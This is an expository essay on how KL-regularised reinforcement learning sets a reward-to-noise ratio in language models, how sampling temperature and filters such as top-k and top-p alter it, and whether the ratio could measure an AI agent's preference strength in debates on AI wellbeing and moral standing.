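# Sampling temperature and whether a trained reward-to-noise ratio is a fact about an AI agent

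## Reward scale, training noise and decoding settings

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how randomly a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses its words. The model produces text piece by piece. At each step, the network scores every possible next piece, and a separate routine uses the scores to choose one. At a low temperature, the routine nearly always picks the piece with the top score, and as the temperature rises, it picks lower-scoring pieces more often. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

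Developers shape those weights partly by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the ones that earned more. In the simplest setting, the reward numbers don't measure how much the resulting agent wants things, because their scale has no effect on which behaviour is best. They are more promising as a measure when training also penalises predictability, or drift from an earlier version of the model, because the scale of the rewards relative to that penalty then determines how often the agent takes one option over another. But whoever runs the finished model picks the temperature, and can switch the randomness off altogether.

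### Reward scale

Theorists usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, and a reward for each change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard version, where the agent's score is the sum of its rewards and a discount factor shrinks the later ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected score.

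Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan's total also goes up tenfold. A robot that could earn 3 points by charging its battery or 2 by sweeping the floor could now earn 30 or 20, so charging still earns more. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches a proof using the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward from taking a certain action now and acting optimally afterwards. Scaling the rewards by a positive constant c turns Q into c·Q, so the action with the largest Q stays the same.

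The sketch also covers adding a constant to every reward, unless the agent can end the task. In that case, as Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) point out in *IncentRL*, a fixed penalty per step gives the agent a reason to finish early. If the task never ends, the same penalty lowers every policy's total equally, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking in both cases.

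The unit of reward is a convention, like the choice between metres and feet. Changing the unit preserves the ratio between two gaps in reward. If A's reward exceeds B's by twice as much as B's exceeds C's, that remains true after multiplying every reward by ten. But the size of a single gap means nothing on its own. Someone who learns only that the reward for charging exceeds the reward for sweeping by 10 can tell that the robot will charge, but not whether the preference is strong or slight.

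### The KL-regularised objective

Developers of language models rarely maximise reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, which serve as the reward. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that a model trained only to maximise these scores can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the scoring network. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

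The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The aim of training is then to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the left-hand sum is the average reward, the right-hand sum is the KL divergence, and the coefficient β sets the price of drift.

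This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Probabilities have to sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives

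π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The trained policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same formula without calculus by showing that any policy's objective value equals the maximum minus β times the KL divergence of that policy from the optimal one. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the optimal policy is unique.

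Take two responses, A and B, and divide one's probability by the other's. The rescaling cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

The quantity in the exponent, the reward gap divided by β, is the reward-to-noise ratio. It determines how much training changes the odds between the two responses. The final odds also depend on the odds before training.

"Noise" is a fair word for what β adds. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a one-line identity showing that subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) and the average log-probability that the reference model gives to those choices. If the reference is uniform, with every option equally likely, the log-probability term is constant and does not affect how policies compare. The KL penalty then amounts to an entropy bonus of weight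 β, a training reward for keeping choices random.

Suppose two options have rewards of 1 and 0, β is 0.5, and the reference is uniform. The ratio of the reward gap to β is 2, so the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the better option gets a probability of 0.88. This mixture maximises reward minus the penalty, even though it chooses the worse option 12% of the time. Always choosing the better option gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 (natural log), about 0.35, for a total of 0.65. Tossing a coin gives an average reward of 0.50 with no penalty. The mixture gives an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of about 0.16, for a total of 0.72.

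Multiplying r and β by the same constant multiplies the whole objective by that constant, so the best policy doesn't change and only the ratio of r to β matters. Wu and colleagues observe this for a penalty on outcomes rather than on responses, but the algebra is identical. Their conclusion that β = 1 is not a universally balanced setting therefore applies here too. The table shows variations on the worked case.

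| Reward gap | β | Reward-to-noise ratio | Better option's probability, reference model | Better option's probability, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.50 | all but about 2 in a billion |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the rewards by ten made no difference to the pure maximiser, but here it turns a mild preference into near-certainty unless β is also multiplied by ten. The bottom row shows why the ratio can't be read directly from behaviour. The reward favours the better option by the same amount as in the top row, yet the trained policy chooses it less than half the time because the reference model strongly favoured the other option.

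The result carries over to tasks with many steps. There the exponent contains a "soft" Q-function, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards, and Skalse and colleagues quote the equation that defines it. Put c·r and c·β into that equation and the solution is c times the old one, so dividing by the new β gives back the old probabilities. (Notation in this literature is treacherous. Dymetman calls β a temperature, and Skalse and colleagues use the letter β for its inverse. From here on, β is the training coefficient and temperature is a decoding setting.)

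The unit that RLHF gives reward describes how consistently human raters choose between responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of rater comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers one response is a logistic function of the reward gap, so a gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time. A developer who then doubles both the scores and β ends up with the same trained model. Zhao also notes that comparisons determine only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, which is enough here because the reward-to-noise ratio uses only those differences.

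When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model could produce. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula describes an ideal optimum. Developers cannot list every possible response to a prompt, so they approximate the optimum with repeated sampling and small updates, and how close they get is an empirical question.

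### From logits to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary: a score that can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z(i), then

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

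In the simplest case, the two options are single tokens, such as the answers "A" and "B" to a multiple-choice question. If the reference model gave them equal probability, the trained model in the worked case has a logit for A that is 2 higher than its logit for B. This gap is the reward-to-noise ratio, and at T = 1 it means the model samples A rather than B with probability 0.88. Sampling at another temperature T divides the gap by T.

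Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling. It is the limit of softmax sampling as the temperature T goes to zero. Because softmax sampling divides the logits by T, it is undefined at T = 0, so software generally treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

Operators can also apply a sampling filter, a rule that removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. Three filters are common:

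- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

Imagine a vocabulary of five tokens with the probabilities in the first row below.

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
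|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however the probabilities are distributed, while top-p and min-p keep more when the network spreads its probability over many plausible continuations. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* establishes that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too. No such training objective therefore has a solution with the zeros in the filtered and greedy rows, which come entirely from decoding.

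The trained policy is the distribution the weights give at T = 1 with no filter. The deployed policy is the distribution after the operator applies the decoding settings, and it is the only one that users of a product encounter. The operator may be the developer, a business customer building on the developer's service, or a person running downloaded weights at home. Any of them can change the settings between requests without changing the weights.

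### Preference strength without feeling

When interests conflict, it usually matters how strongly each party cares. For creatures that feel, intensity of feeling is an obvious measure, so a migraine outweighs an itch. Several philosophers now argue that a being could matter morally without feeling anything. If they are right, we need some other measure of preference strength to compare such a being's claims with one another or with ours.

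In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, systems that wrap a language model in software for memory and planning. They quote Robert Stalnaker for the widely held theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They describe a character in a simulated town whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. If its disposition to act this way is a desire, and if a life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, then things can go well or badly for the agent. They deny that wellbeing also requires consciousness, though they do not claim to have shown conclusively that any AI system has wellbeing.

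They also argue in favour of the desire-satisfaction theory that it makes weighing one good against another straightforward, but they do not say how to do the weighing. Presumably a stronger desire counts for more, in which case a ranking of outcomes is not enough, because it does not show how much stronger one desire is than another. If desires are dispositions to act, it is natural to measure their strength by the strength of those dispositions, which choice probabilities express as numbers.

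Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, would resist that step. He agrees that a being without consciousness could have welfare, but he thinks this requires desires that involve positive affect, meaning an emotion or something like it, and not merely behavioural desires. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what they were most motivated to do, but still gives something up. Corporations also pursue aims, yet few people think a corporation can suffer a harm that matters for its own sake. Affect need not be conscious. In experiments he cites, faces flashed too briefly to notice changed how much thirsty people drank, but not how they said they felt. Many theories tie emotion to the monitoring of bodily states, which is an obstacle to attributing affect to a disembodied language model, although Mogensen allows that those theories may be too closely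 modelled on animals. If he is right, the strength of a desire presumably lies in the affect, and a number derived from choice probabilities could at best be evidence of it.

Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds off, though he gets no enjoyment from it and sees no good in it. One could train an artificial version of him with a reward-to-noise ratio of 2 or of 20 for switching on radios. The ratio would describe the strength of the disposition exactly, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent has anything at stake.

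Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can ground moral standing, as welfare can. An agent that reflects rationally, judges reasonably accurately what is worth doing, and did not get its values through the wrong kind of manipulation could have a claim to respect even if nothing could benefit or harm it. It is less clear how much the strength of such an agent's preferences matters. A competent refusal may bind other people even if the agent only slightly preferred to refuse. But when the agent's choices conflict with each other or with someone else's, how firmly it holds to each one seems relevant.

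None of these works discusses β or decoding, and none proposes the reward-to-noise ratio as a measure of anything. But the ratio is a natural candidate for anyone who accepts that desire or agency without feeling can matter, because it concerns choice, presupposes no inner experience and, unlike the raw reward, does not change when someone changes the reward's units.

The developer sets the reward-to-noise ratio during training by choosing the rewards and β. The sampling temperature is chosen later, often by someone else. A bank may run a model at T = 0 to get repeatable answers, while a games studio runs the same weights at T = 1.2 to get varied ones. The two products will then choose the better option at different rates, which raises the question of whether there is a single answer to how strongly the agent prefers that option.

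## What temperature and sampling filters do to a trained reward-to-noise ratio

The bank and the games studio run the same weights, so any difference between their products comes from decoding. When the choice is between two single tokens, a short formula gives the size of that difference. If training reached its optimum, the gap between the two logits is the reference log odds plus the reward-to-noise ratio. Temperature divides that gap, so

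log [P(A)/P(B)] = (1/T) × ( log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β )

Training fixes everything inside the outer brackets. The operator picks T.

If the reference model is uniform, its log odds are zero and the right-hand side reduces to the reward gap divided by Tβ, so temperature multiplies β. In the worked case from the previous section, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the better option has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5, and 0.84 at the studio's T = 1.2. At the bank's T = 0, greedy decoding always picks it. A model trained at β = 0.5 and run at T = 0.5 makes this choice exactly as often as a model trained at β = 0.25 and run at T = 1. Someone who knew the reward gap and saw only the choices could work out the product Tβ, but not T or β separately.

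The two numbers can stand in for each other here because the operator is solving the same kind of problem that the developer solved in training, with the finished model's logits in place of the rewards. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as exact solutions to a problem that trades the model's expected score against a regulariser. For temperature sampling, the score is the logit and the regulariser is entropy with weight T.

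### Lowering T and lowering β

Real reference models are not uniform, so the two numbers differ. In the last row of the previous section's first table, the reference model gave the better option, A, a probability of only 0.1 and the other option, B, a probability of 0.9. The reward gap was 1 and β was 0.5. The reference log odds of A over B are therefore log(0.1/0.9), about −2.20, and the reward-to-noise ratio is 2. The table below compares changing the temperature with retraining.

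| Training and decoding | Reference term | Reward term | Log odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | −2.20 | +2.00 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.5, T = 0.5 | −4.39 | +4.00 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.25, T = 1 | −2.20 | +4.00 | +1.80 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.5, T = 2 | −1.10 | +1.00 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| β = 1, T = 1 | −2.20 | +1.00 | −1.20 | 0.23 |

Halving T and halving β both double the reward term, but halving T also doubles the reference term, which here is larger and favors the lower-reward option. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model choose the higher-reward option less often, while retraining it with half the β makes it choose that option nearly twice as often. Raising the temperature makes the model choose the higher-reward option more often, whereas retraining it with a higher β would make it do so less often.

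Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so no temperature turns the less likely of two tokens into the more likely one. Changing β can, and with these numbers the order switches at β = 1/log 9, or about 0.455. Training at β = 0.45 instead of 0.5 would have given A a probability of 0.51, and lowering the temperature would then have raised that probability.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, keep the two effects apart by giving each its own exponent. In the notation used here, their "tempered and tilted" distribution is

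π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^a · exp(b · r(y))

where a sharpens or flattens the reference and b sets the pull of the reward. Ordinary KL-regularised training has a = 1 and b = 1/β. Retraining with a smaller β raises b and leaves a alone. Sampling at temperature T multiplies both by 1/T. An operator who holds the reference model as well as the trained one can combine their logits to move b by itself, but the ordinary temperature setting always moves the pair.

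Wang and colleagues also prove that sharpening the reference is equivalent to leaving it alone and paying the model extra for responses that the reference already found likely. Applied to temperature, their result gives an exact translation. Sampling at T has the same effect as retraining with coefficient Tβ and the reward

r(y) + β(1 − T) · log π₀(y)

At T = 0.5 in the worked case, the added term is 0.25 × log π₀. It lowers A's reward by 0.58 and B's by only 0.03, which cuts A's advantage from 1 to 0.45. Halving the temperature in effect halves β and also changes what the model is rewarded for.

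A smaller β always gives an optimum with at least as high an average training reward, but a lower T may not. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested several preference-trained models at four temperatures and scored their output with a "gold" reward that stood in for the true objective. Consistent with this, every model scored highest at T = 0.7 and considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the models were not trained on the gold reward and their answers were many tokens long.

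Temperature divides the log odds between every pair of options by the same number. If the trained policy has log odds of 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, sampling at T = 0.5 makes them 4 and 2. The first remains twice the second at any temperature above zero, so lowering the temperature rescales log odds much as a change of unit rescales rewards.

### Filters

Unlike temperature, sampling filters don't change the odds between the tokens they keep. In the formula for top-k in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the rescaling divides every surviving token's probability by the same constant, which cancels when one survivor's probability is divided by another's. Top-p and min-p rescale in the same way. In the previous section's five-token table, the first token is twice as likely as the second with no filter and under all three filters.

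When a filter removes a token, that token's odds against any remaining token fall to zero. The filter therefore leaves the trained ratio unchanged for some pairs of options and eliminates it for others.

Multiplying the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same factor is a convention. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) separates selecting tokens from rescaling their probabilities, and points out that the rescaling could give extra weight to the more probable survivors. Such a rule would also change the odds among the survivors.

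A filter has a cut-off, so a small difference in training can make a very large difference in deployment. In the worked case, B has a probability of 0.55, so top-p with p = 0.5 keeps B and removes A. If the developer had trained at β = 0.45, A would have had a probability of 0.51, and the same filter would have kept A and removed B. That change in β moves A's probability from 0.45 to 0.51 without the filter and from 0 to 1 with it.

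Whether a token survives a filter can also depend on which other tokens are available. In the five-token example, the second and third tokens have odds of 5 to 3, and top-k with k = 2 removes the third. If the first token were unavailable, both would survive, again at 5 to 3. This can't happen with softmax sampling alone, because the odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits.

The operator's settings also interact. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at every temperature. But if the software applies the temperature before the filter, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps two of the five tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and four at T = 2.

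### Answers of several tokens

So far each option has been one token. The training theory concerns complete responses, but the decoding routine applies the temperature to one token at a time. Applying it to a complete response would mean raising the probability of each possible response to the power 1/T and rescaling once. The two procedures are not equivalent. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the contrary belief a common misconception.

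Imagine a model that opens its answer with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). After X it has ten equally likely endings, and after Y only one. The ten X answers have a probability of 0.06 each, and the Y answer has 0.40. At T = 0.5 every probability gets squared:

- **Whole answers:** the X answers contribute 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the Y answer 0.4² = 0.16, so Y gets 0.16/0.196, or 0.82.
- **Token by token:** the first token compares 0.6² = 0.36 with 0.4² = 0.16, so Y gets 0.16/0.52, or 0.31.

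Whole-answer cooling squares each answer's probability and then adds the squares. Token-level cooling adds the probabilities of an opening's endings first and then squares the total, which favours an opening with many mediocre continuations. Karan and Du give a general condition for when the two methods favour different openings. If one opening has probability ε and a single ending, and a rival has a higher probability ε′ spread evenly over N endings, the methods disagree whenever ε exceeds ε′/N^(1−T). With these numbers the threshold is 0.6/√10, about 0.19, and Y's probability is well above that.

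Whole-answer cooling can also give the less likely first token a lower probability than token-level cooling does. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the first-token probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the likelier token leads to two endings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other leads to two endings with probabilities of 0.5 each. Token-level cooling at a temperature of 0.5 again gives the less likely token 0.31, because nothing after the first token affects that figure. Whole-answer cooling gives it 0.21.

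With the reward included again, the X and Y probabilities are what training would produce if the reference model gave all eleven answers equal probability and the reward-to-noise ratio favouring the Y answer over each of the others were 1.90.

| Decoding | Y answer | Each X answer | Log odds, Y answer against one X answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.90 |
| Whole-answer, T = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 3.79 |
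| Token-level, T = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 1.49 |

The reference model is uniform over answers, so by the single-choice formula, halving T should double the log odds. Whole-answer cooling does this, but token-level cooling, the kind available to operators, reduces the log odds. The highest-reward answer becomes less common at the lower temperature, even though the reference model didn't favour any other answer over it.

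The proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) locates the source of the discrepancy. At every step, token-level sampling divides by a constant Z, the sum of all the next-token probabilities raised to the power 1/T, and Z depends on the text so far. For two complete answers y and y′, this gives

log odds at T = (1/T) × (log odds at T = 1) + Σ log Z(y′) − Σ log Z(y)

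where each sum runs over the steps of that answer. When T is below 1, Z is small wherever the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so cooling gives a relative boost to answers that pass through such steps. In the example, Z is 0.1 after X and 1 after Y, and the correction is log 0.1, or −2.30, which takes 3.79 down to 1.49. The two procedures agree only if the Z values multiply to the same number for every answer.

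*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same gap as a factor on each candidate token. The factor is the sum, over all possible continuations, of the continuation's probability raised to the power 1/T. Multiplying the token-level weights by these factors gives whole-answer sampling. The last token has no continuations, so token-level and whole-answer sampling are the same there. The single-choice formula is therefore safe for a one-token reply to a multiple-choice question, provided the model writes nothing before it.

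Filters have the same problem. With top-k at k = 5, both openings in the X and Y example survive, but only five of the ten X endings do. Once the model has written X, each surviving ending has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The probability of a surviving X answer therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.12, while the Y answer stays at 0.40. This doubles the odds of that X answer relative to the Y answer, even though the odds between surviving tokens are unchanged at every step.

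The wording of an agent's actions also affects how temperature changes their probabilities. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". The model gives each a probability of 0.3 and leaves 0.1 for irrelevant replies. An operator might lower the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant replies, but this also favors the tapping actions. Because two actions start with "tap", that word is twice as likely as "close" to come first at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is four times as likely, so each tapping action becomes twice as likely as closing the door. As T approaches zero, "close door" almost disappears. If each action began with a different word, all three would stay equally likely.

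Lowering the temperature can reverse which of two answers is more likely if one of them has several phrasings. Suppose a model has ten ways of saying yes, each with probability 0.06, and one way of saying no, with probability 0.4. The total probability of yes is 60% at T = 1 but 18% at T = 0.5, even though the order of the individual tokens stays the same. The same arithmetic applies when ten lines of reasoning lead to one conclusion and a single, likelier line leads to another.

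### Attempts to cool whole answers

Sampling whole answers exactly would require summing the probabilities of every possible text, each raised to a power, which is infeasible. Shih and colleagues approximated it by further training a copy of the model on ordinary text, giving each passage more weight when the original model assigned a higher probability to what came next. In theory, the only optimum of this training is the whole-answer distribution. But the weights varied wildly, so for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they looked only eight tokens ahead and capped the largest weights.

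The gains were small. The method gave a better trade-off between likelihood and repetition, especially for the medium and large versions of GPT-2. On 1,400 multiple-choice analogy questions, it beat both alternatives in four of six settings. In one version of the test, three choices started with the same word, which is where token-level cooling should do worst. The large model improved from 29.0% to 31.7% with greedy decoding on that version, but the small model fell from 27.5% to 23.0%.

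Karan and Du did not change the models' weights. They used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. After ten attempts, it adds another block. They aimed for a whole-answer temperature of 0.25. The procedure generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their comparison included the same models after reinforcement learning on maths problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks.

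| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary sampling | Token-level cooling | Karan and Du's sampler | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

The sampler uses no reward, so in the log-odds formula it sharpens only the reference term. Most of the improvement on MATH500 comes from simply lowering the temperature for each token. The comparison with reinforcement learning also favors the sampler more for Phi than for Qwen, because reinforcement learning made Phi worse at programming.

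Later work casts doubt on whether the sampler reaches its target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran it for 400 steps and found that at low temperatures it accepted nearly any rewrite that raised the probability and then got stuck. They then trained models to match the whole-answer distribution directly. An instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 78.4% on MATH500, against 75.4% for token-level cooling, but the untuned version ended up producing answers that were far too short. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, and a whole-answer temperature of 0.25 raises that number to the fourth power. Whole-answer cooling thus follows the formula but still amplifies the reference model's higher probability for short texts, which the reward may have had nothing to do with.

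The advantage mostly disappears on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and got 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding at 11.1%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with training on a reward for correct answers. With two models of about 3 billion parameters on easier maths, sharpening at decoding time beat ordinary sampling and sometimes rivalled the reward-trained models. With a 4-billion-parameter model on recent competition problems, sharpening did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on the reward still helped. The log-odds formula suggests that this may be because the effect of lowering T depends on which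 answer the reference model favours. If it favours the correct answer, lowering T and lowering β both make that answer more likely. If it favours a wrong one, as it presumably does more often on hard problems, lowering T makes the error more likely and only the reward term can overcome it. When Mittal and colleagues combined a sharpened reference with the reward, accuracy on MATH500 rose as β fell.

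## What is left when decoding becomes deterministic

A model's choices become certain as its developer lowers β towards zero in training or as an operator lowers T towards zero in decoding. But the model can give different answers in the two cases.

### Two limits

As β shrinks, the reward term in the trained log odds grows without bound while the reference term stays fixed. The higher-reward option therefore eventually becomes the more likely one, provided its reference probability was above zero.

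Lowering T ends by picking the option with the largest trained log-probability, which at the optimum is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Multiplying by β doesn't change which option comes top, so for a single choice greedy decoding picks the option with the highest

r(y) + β log π₀(y)

In the running example where the reference model favoured B by 0.9 to 0.1, the two limits disagree.

| Option | Reward | Reference probability | Reward + β log reference probability, β = 0.5 | Share as β → 0, with T = 1 | Share as T → 0, with β = 0.5 |
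|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 |

Greedy decoding returns B every time, although B received less reward in training. At T = 1, the same weights return A 45% of the time.

The output quickly becomes almost certain as β falls. At β = 0.05 the reward-to-noise ratio is 20, and B appears about twice in 100 million draws. The speed depends on the kind of penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for training that uses the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference model to the trained one. With the same numbers, B's share is at most 4.5%, and the actual share is very close to that. B's share still goes to zero as β does, but only in proportion to β.

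The condition about reference probabilities matters more when an agent chooses from a continuum. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for exactly one half. A uniform reference policy picks one half with probability zero, so the agent's limiting policy as β vanishes earns nothing. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, and softmax gives every token some probability, so its limiting policy does earn the highest reward.

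### Lost magnitudes

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding an independent random number, scaled by T, to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which economists use in standard models of consumer choice. At T = 0 the added noise is zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest logit. They point out that only the ranking of the logits then matters, and the size of the differences between them has no effect.

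At T = 1, a log-odds gap of 0.001 gives the favoured option a probability of 50.02%, and a gap of 1,000 gives it odds that take 435 digits to write out. Greedy decoding picks the favoured option with certainty in both cases. So if the reference model is indifferent, agents trained with reward-to-noise ratios of 2 and 20 for switching on radios will both switch on every radio they come across.

Even the ranking is only partly visible. A greedy choice from five options shows which one has the top logit, but not the order of the other four. To learn that order, an observer has to remove the top option and ask again, or offer the options in pairs, and assume that changing which options are offered doesn't change their logits.

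Most of the evidence about magnitude disappears well before T reaches zero. The table shows this for two options with a log-odds gap of 2 at T = 1.

| T | Log odds | The losing option appears about once in | Expected appearances in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 draws | 119 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 56 draws | 18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 22,000 draws | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 485 million draws | 0.000002 |

Someone who draws 1,000 times at T = 0.1 will almost certainly see the same option every time. That result rules out small gaps. With 95% confidence, the other option's probability is below about 0.003, so the log odds are above 5.8 at T = 0.1 and the gap at T = 1 is above 0.58. But gaps of 2, 20 and 200 would almost certainly have given the same result.

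A low temperature makes very small gaps easier to measure. A gap of 0.05 makes the favoured option 51% likely at T = 1, which 1,000 draws can't reliably tell from an even split. At T = 0.1 the same option is 62% likely and the preference is obvious. For a fixed number of draws, the estimate of a gap is most precise when the gap divided by T is about 2.4, so lowering T shifts the range of measurable gaps downwards. At T = 0, no gap can be measured.

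None of this affects someone who can read the logits. Buchanan and Foster read them for models with downloadable weights, and estimated the preferences of closed models from repeated sampled choices. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, while their order mostly stayed the same. Greedy choices would hide nearly all of that instability, because a change in strength shows up at T = 0 only if it is large enough to reverse the order.

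### Traces of β in greedy choices

Although T drops out of the greedy rule, β remains in it. In a single choice, β has an effect when the reward and the reference model favour different options. Greedy decoding picks A over B if

[r(A) − r(B)]/β > log [π₀(B)/π₀(A)]

The left-hand side is the reward-to-noise ratio and the right-hand side is the reference model's log odds against A. An observer who has the reference model can learn only which side is larger from one greedy choice. With several choices, the observer can narrow down the ratio if the reference model's log odds vary across them and the reward gap stays the same.

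| Reference probability of A | Greedy choice, ratio 1 | Greedy choice, ratio 2 | Greedy choice, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | A | A |
| 0.20 | B | A | A |
| 0.05 | B | B | A |
| 0.01 | B | B | B |

An agent that picks A in the second row and B in the third must have a ratio between 1.4 and 2.9. More rows would narrow the range. A set of deterministic choices can therefore still reveal magnitude, provided there is something of known size to trade it against. Choices between gambles can reveal preference strength in a similar way.

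This test would be awkward in practice. The natural way to shift the reference model's leaning is to reword the prompt, but that may also shift the reward. The inequality also assumes that training reached its optimum. Still, it shows that making each choice certain doesn't alone prevent us from recovering the ratio from behaviour.

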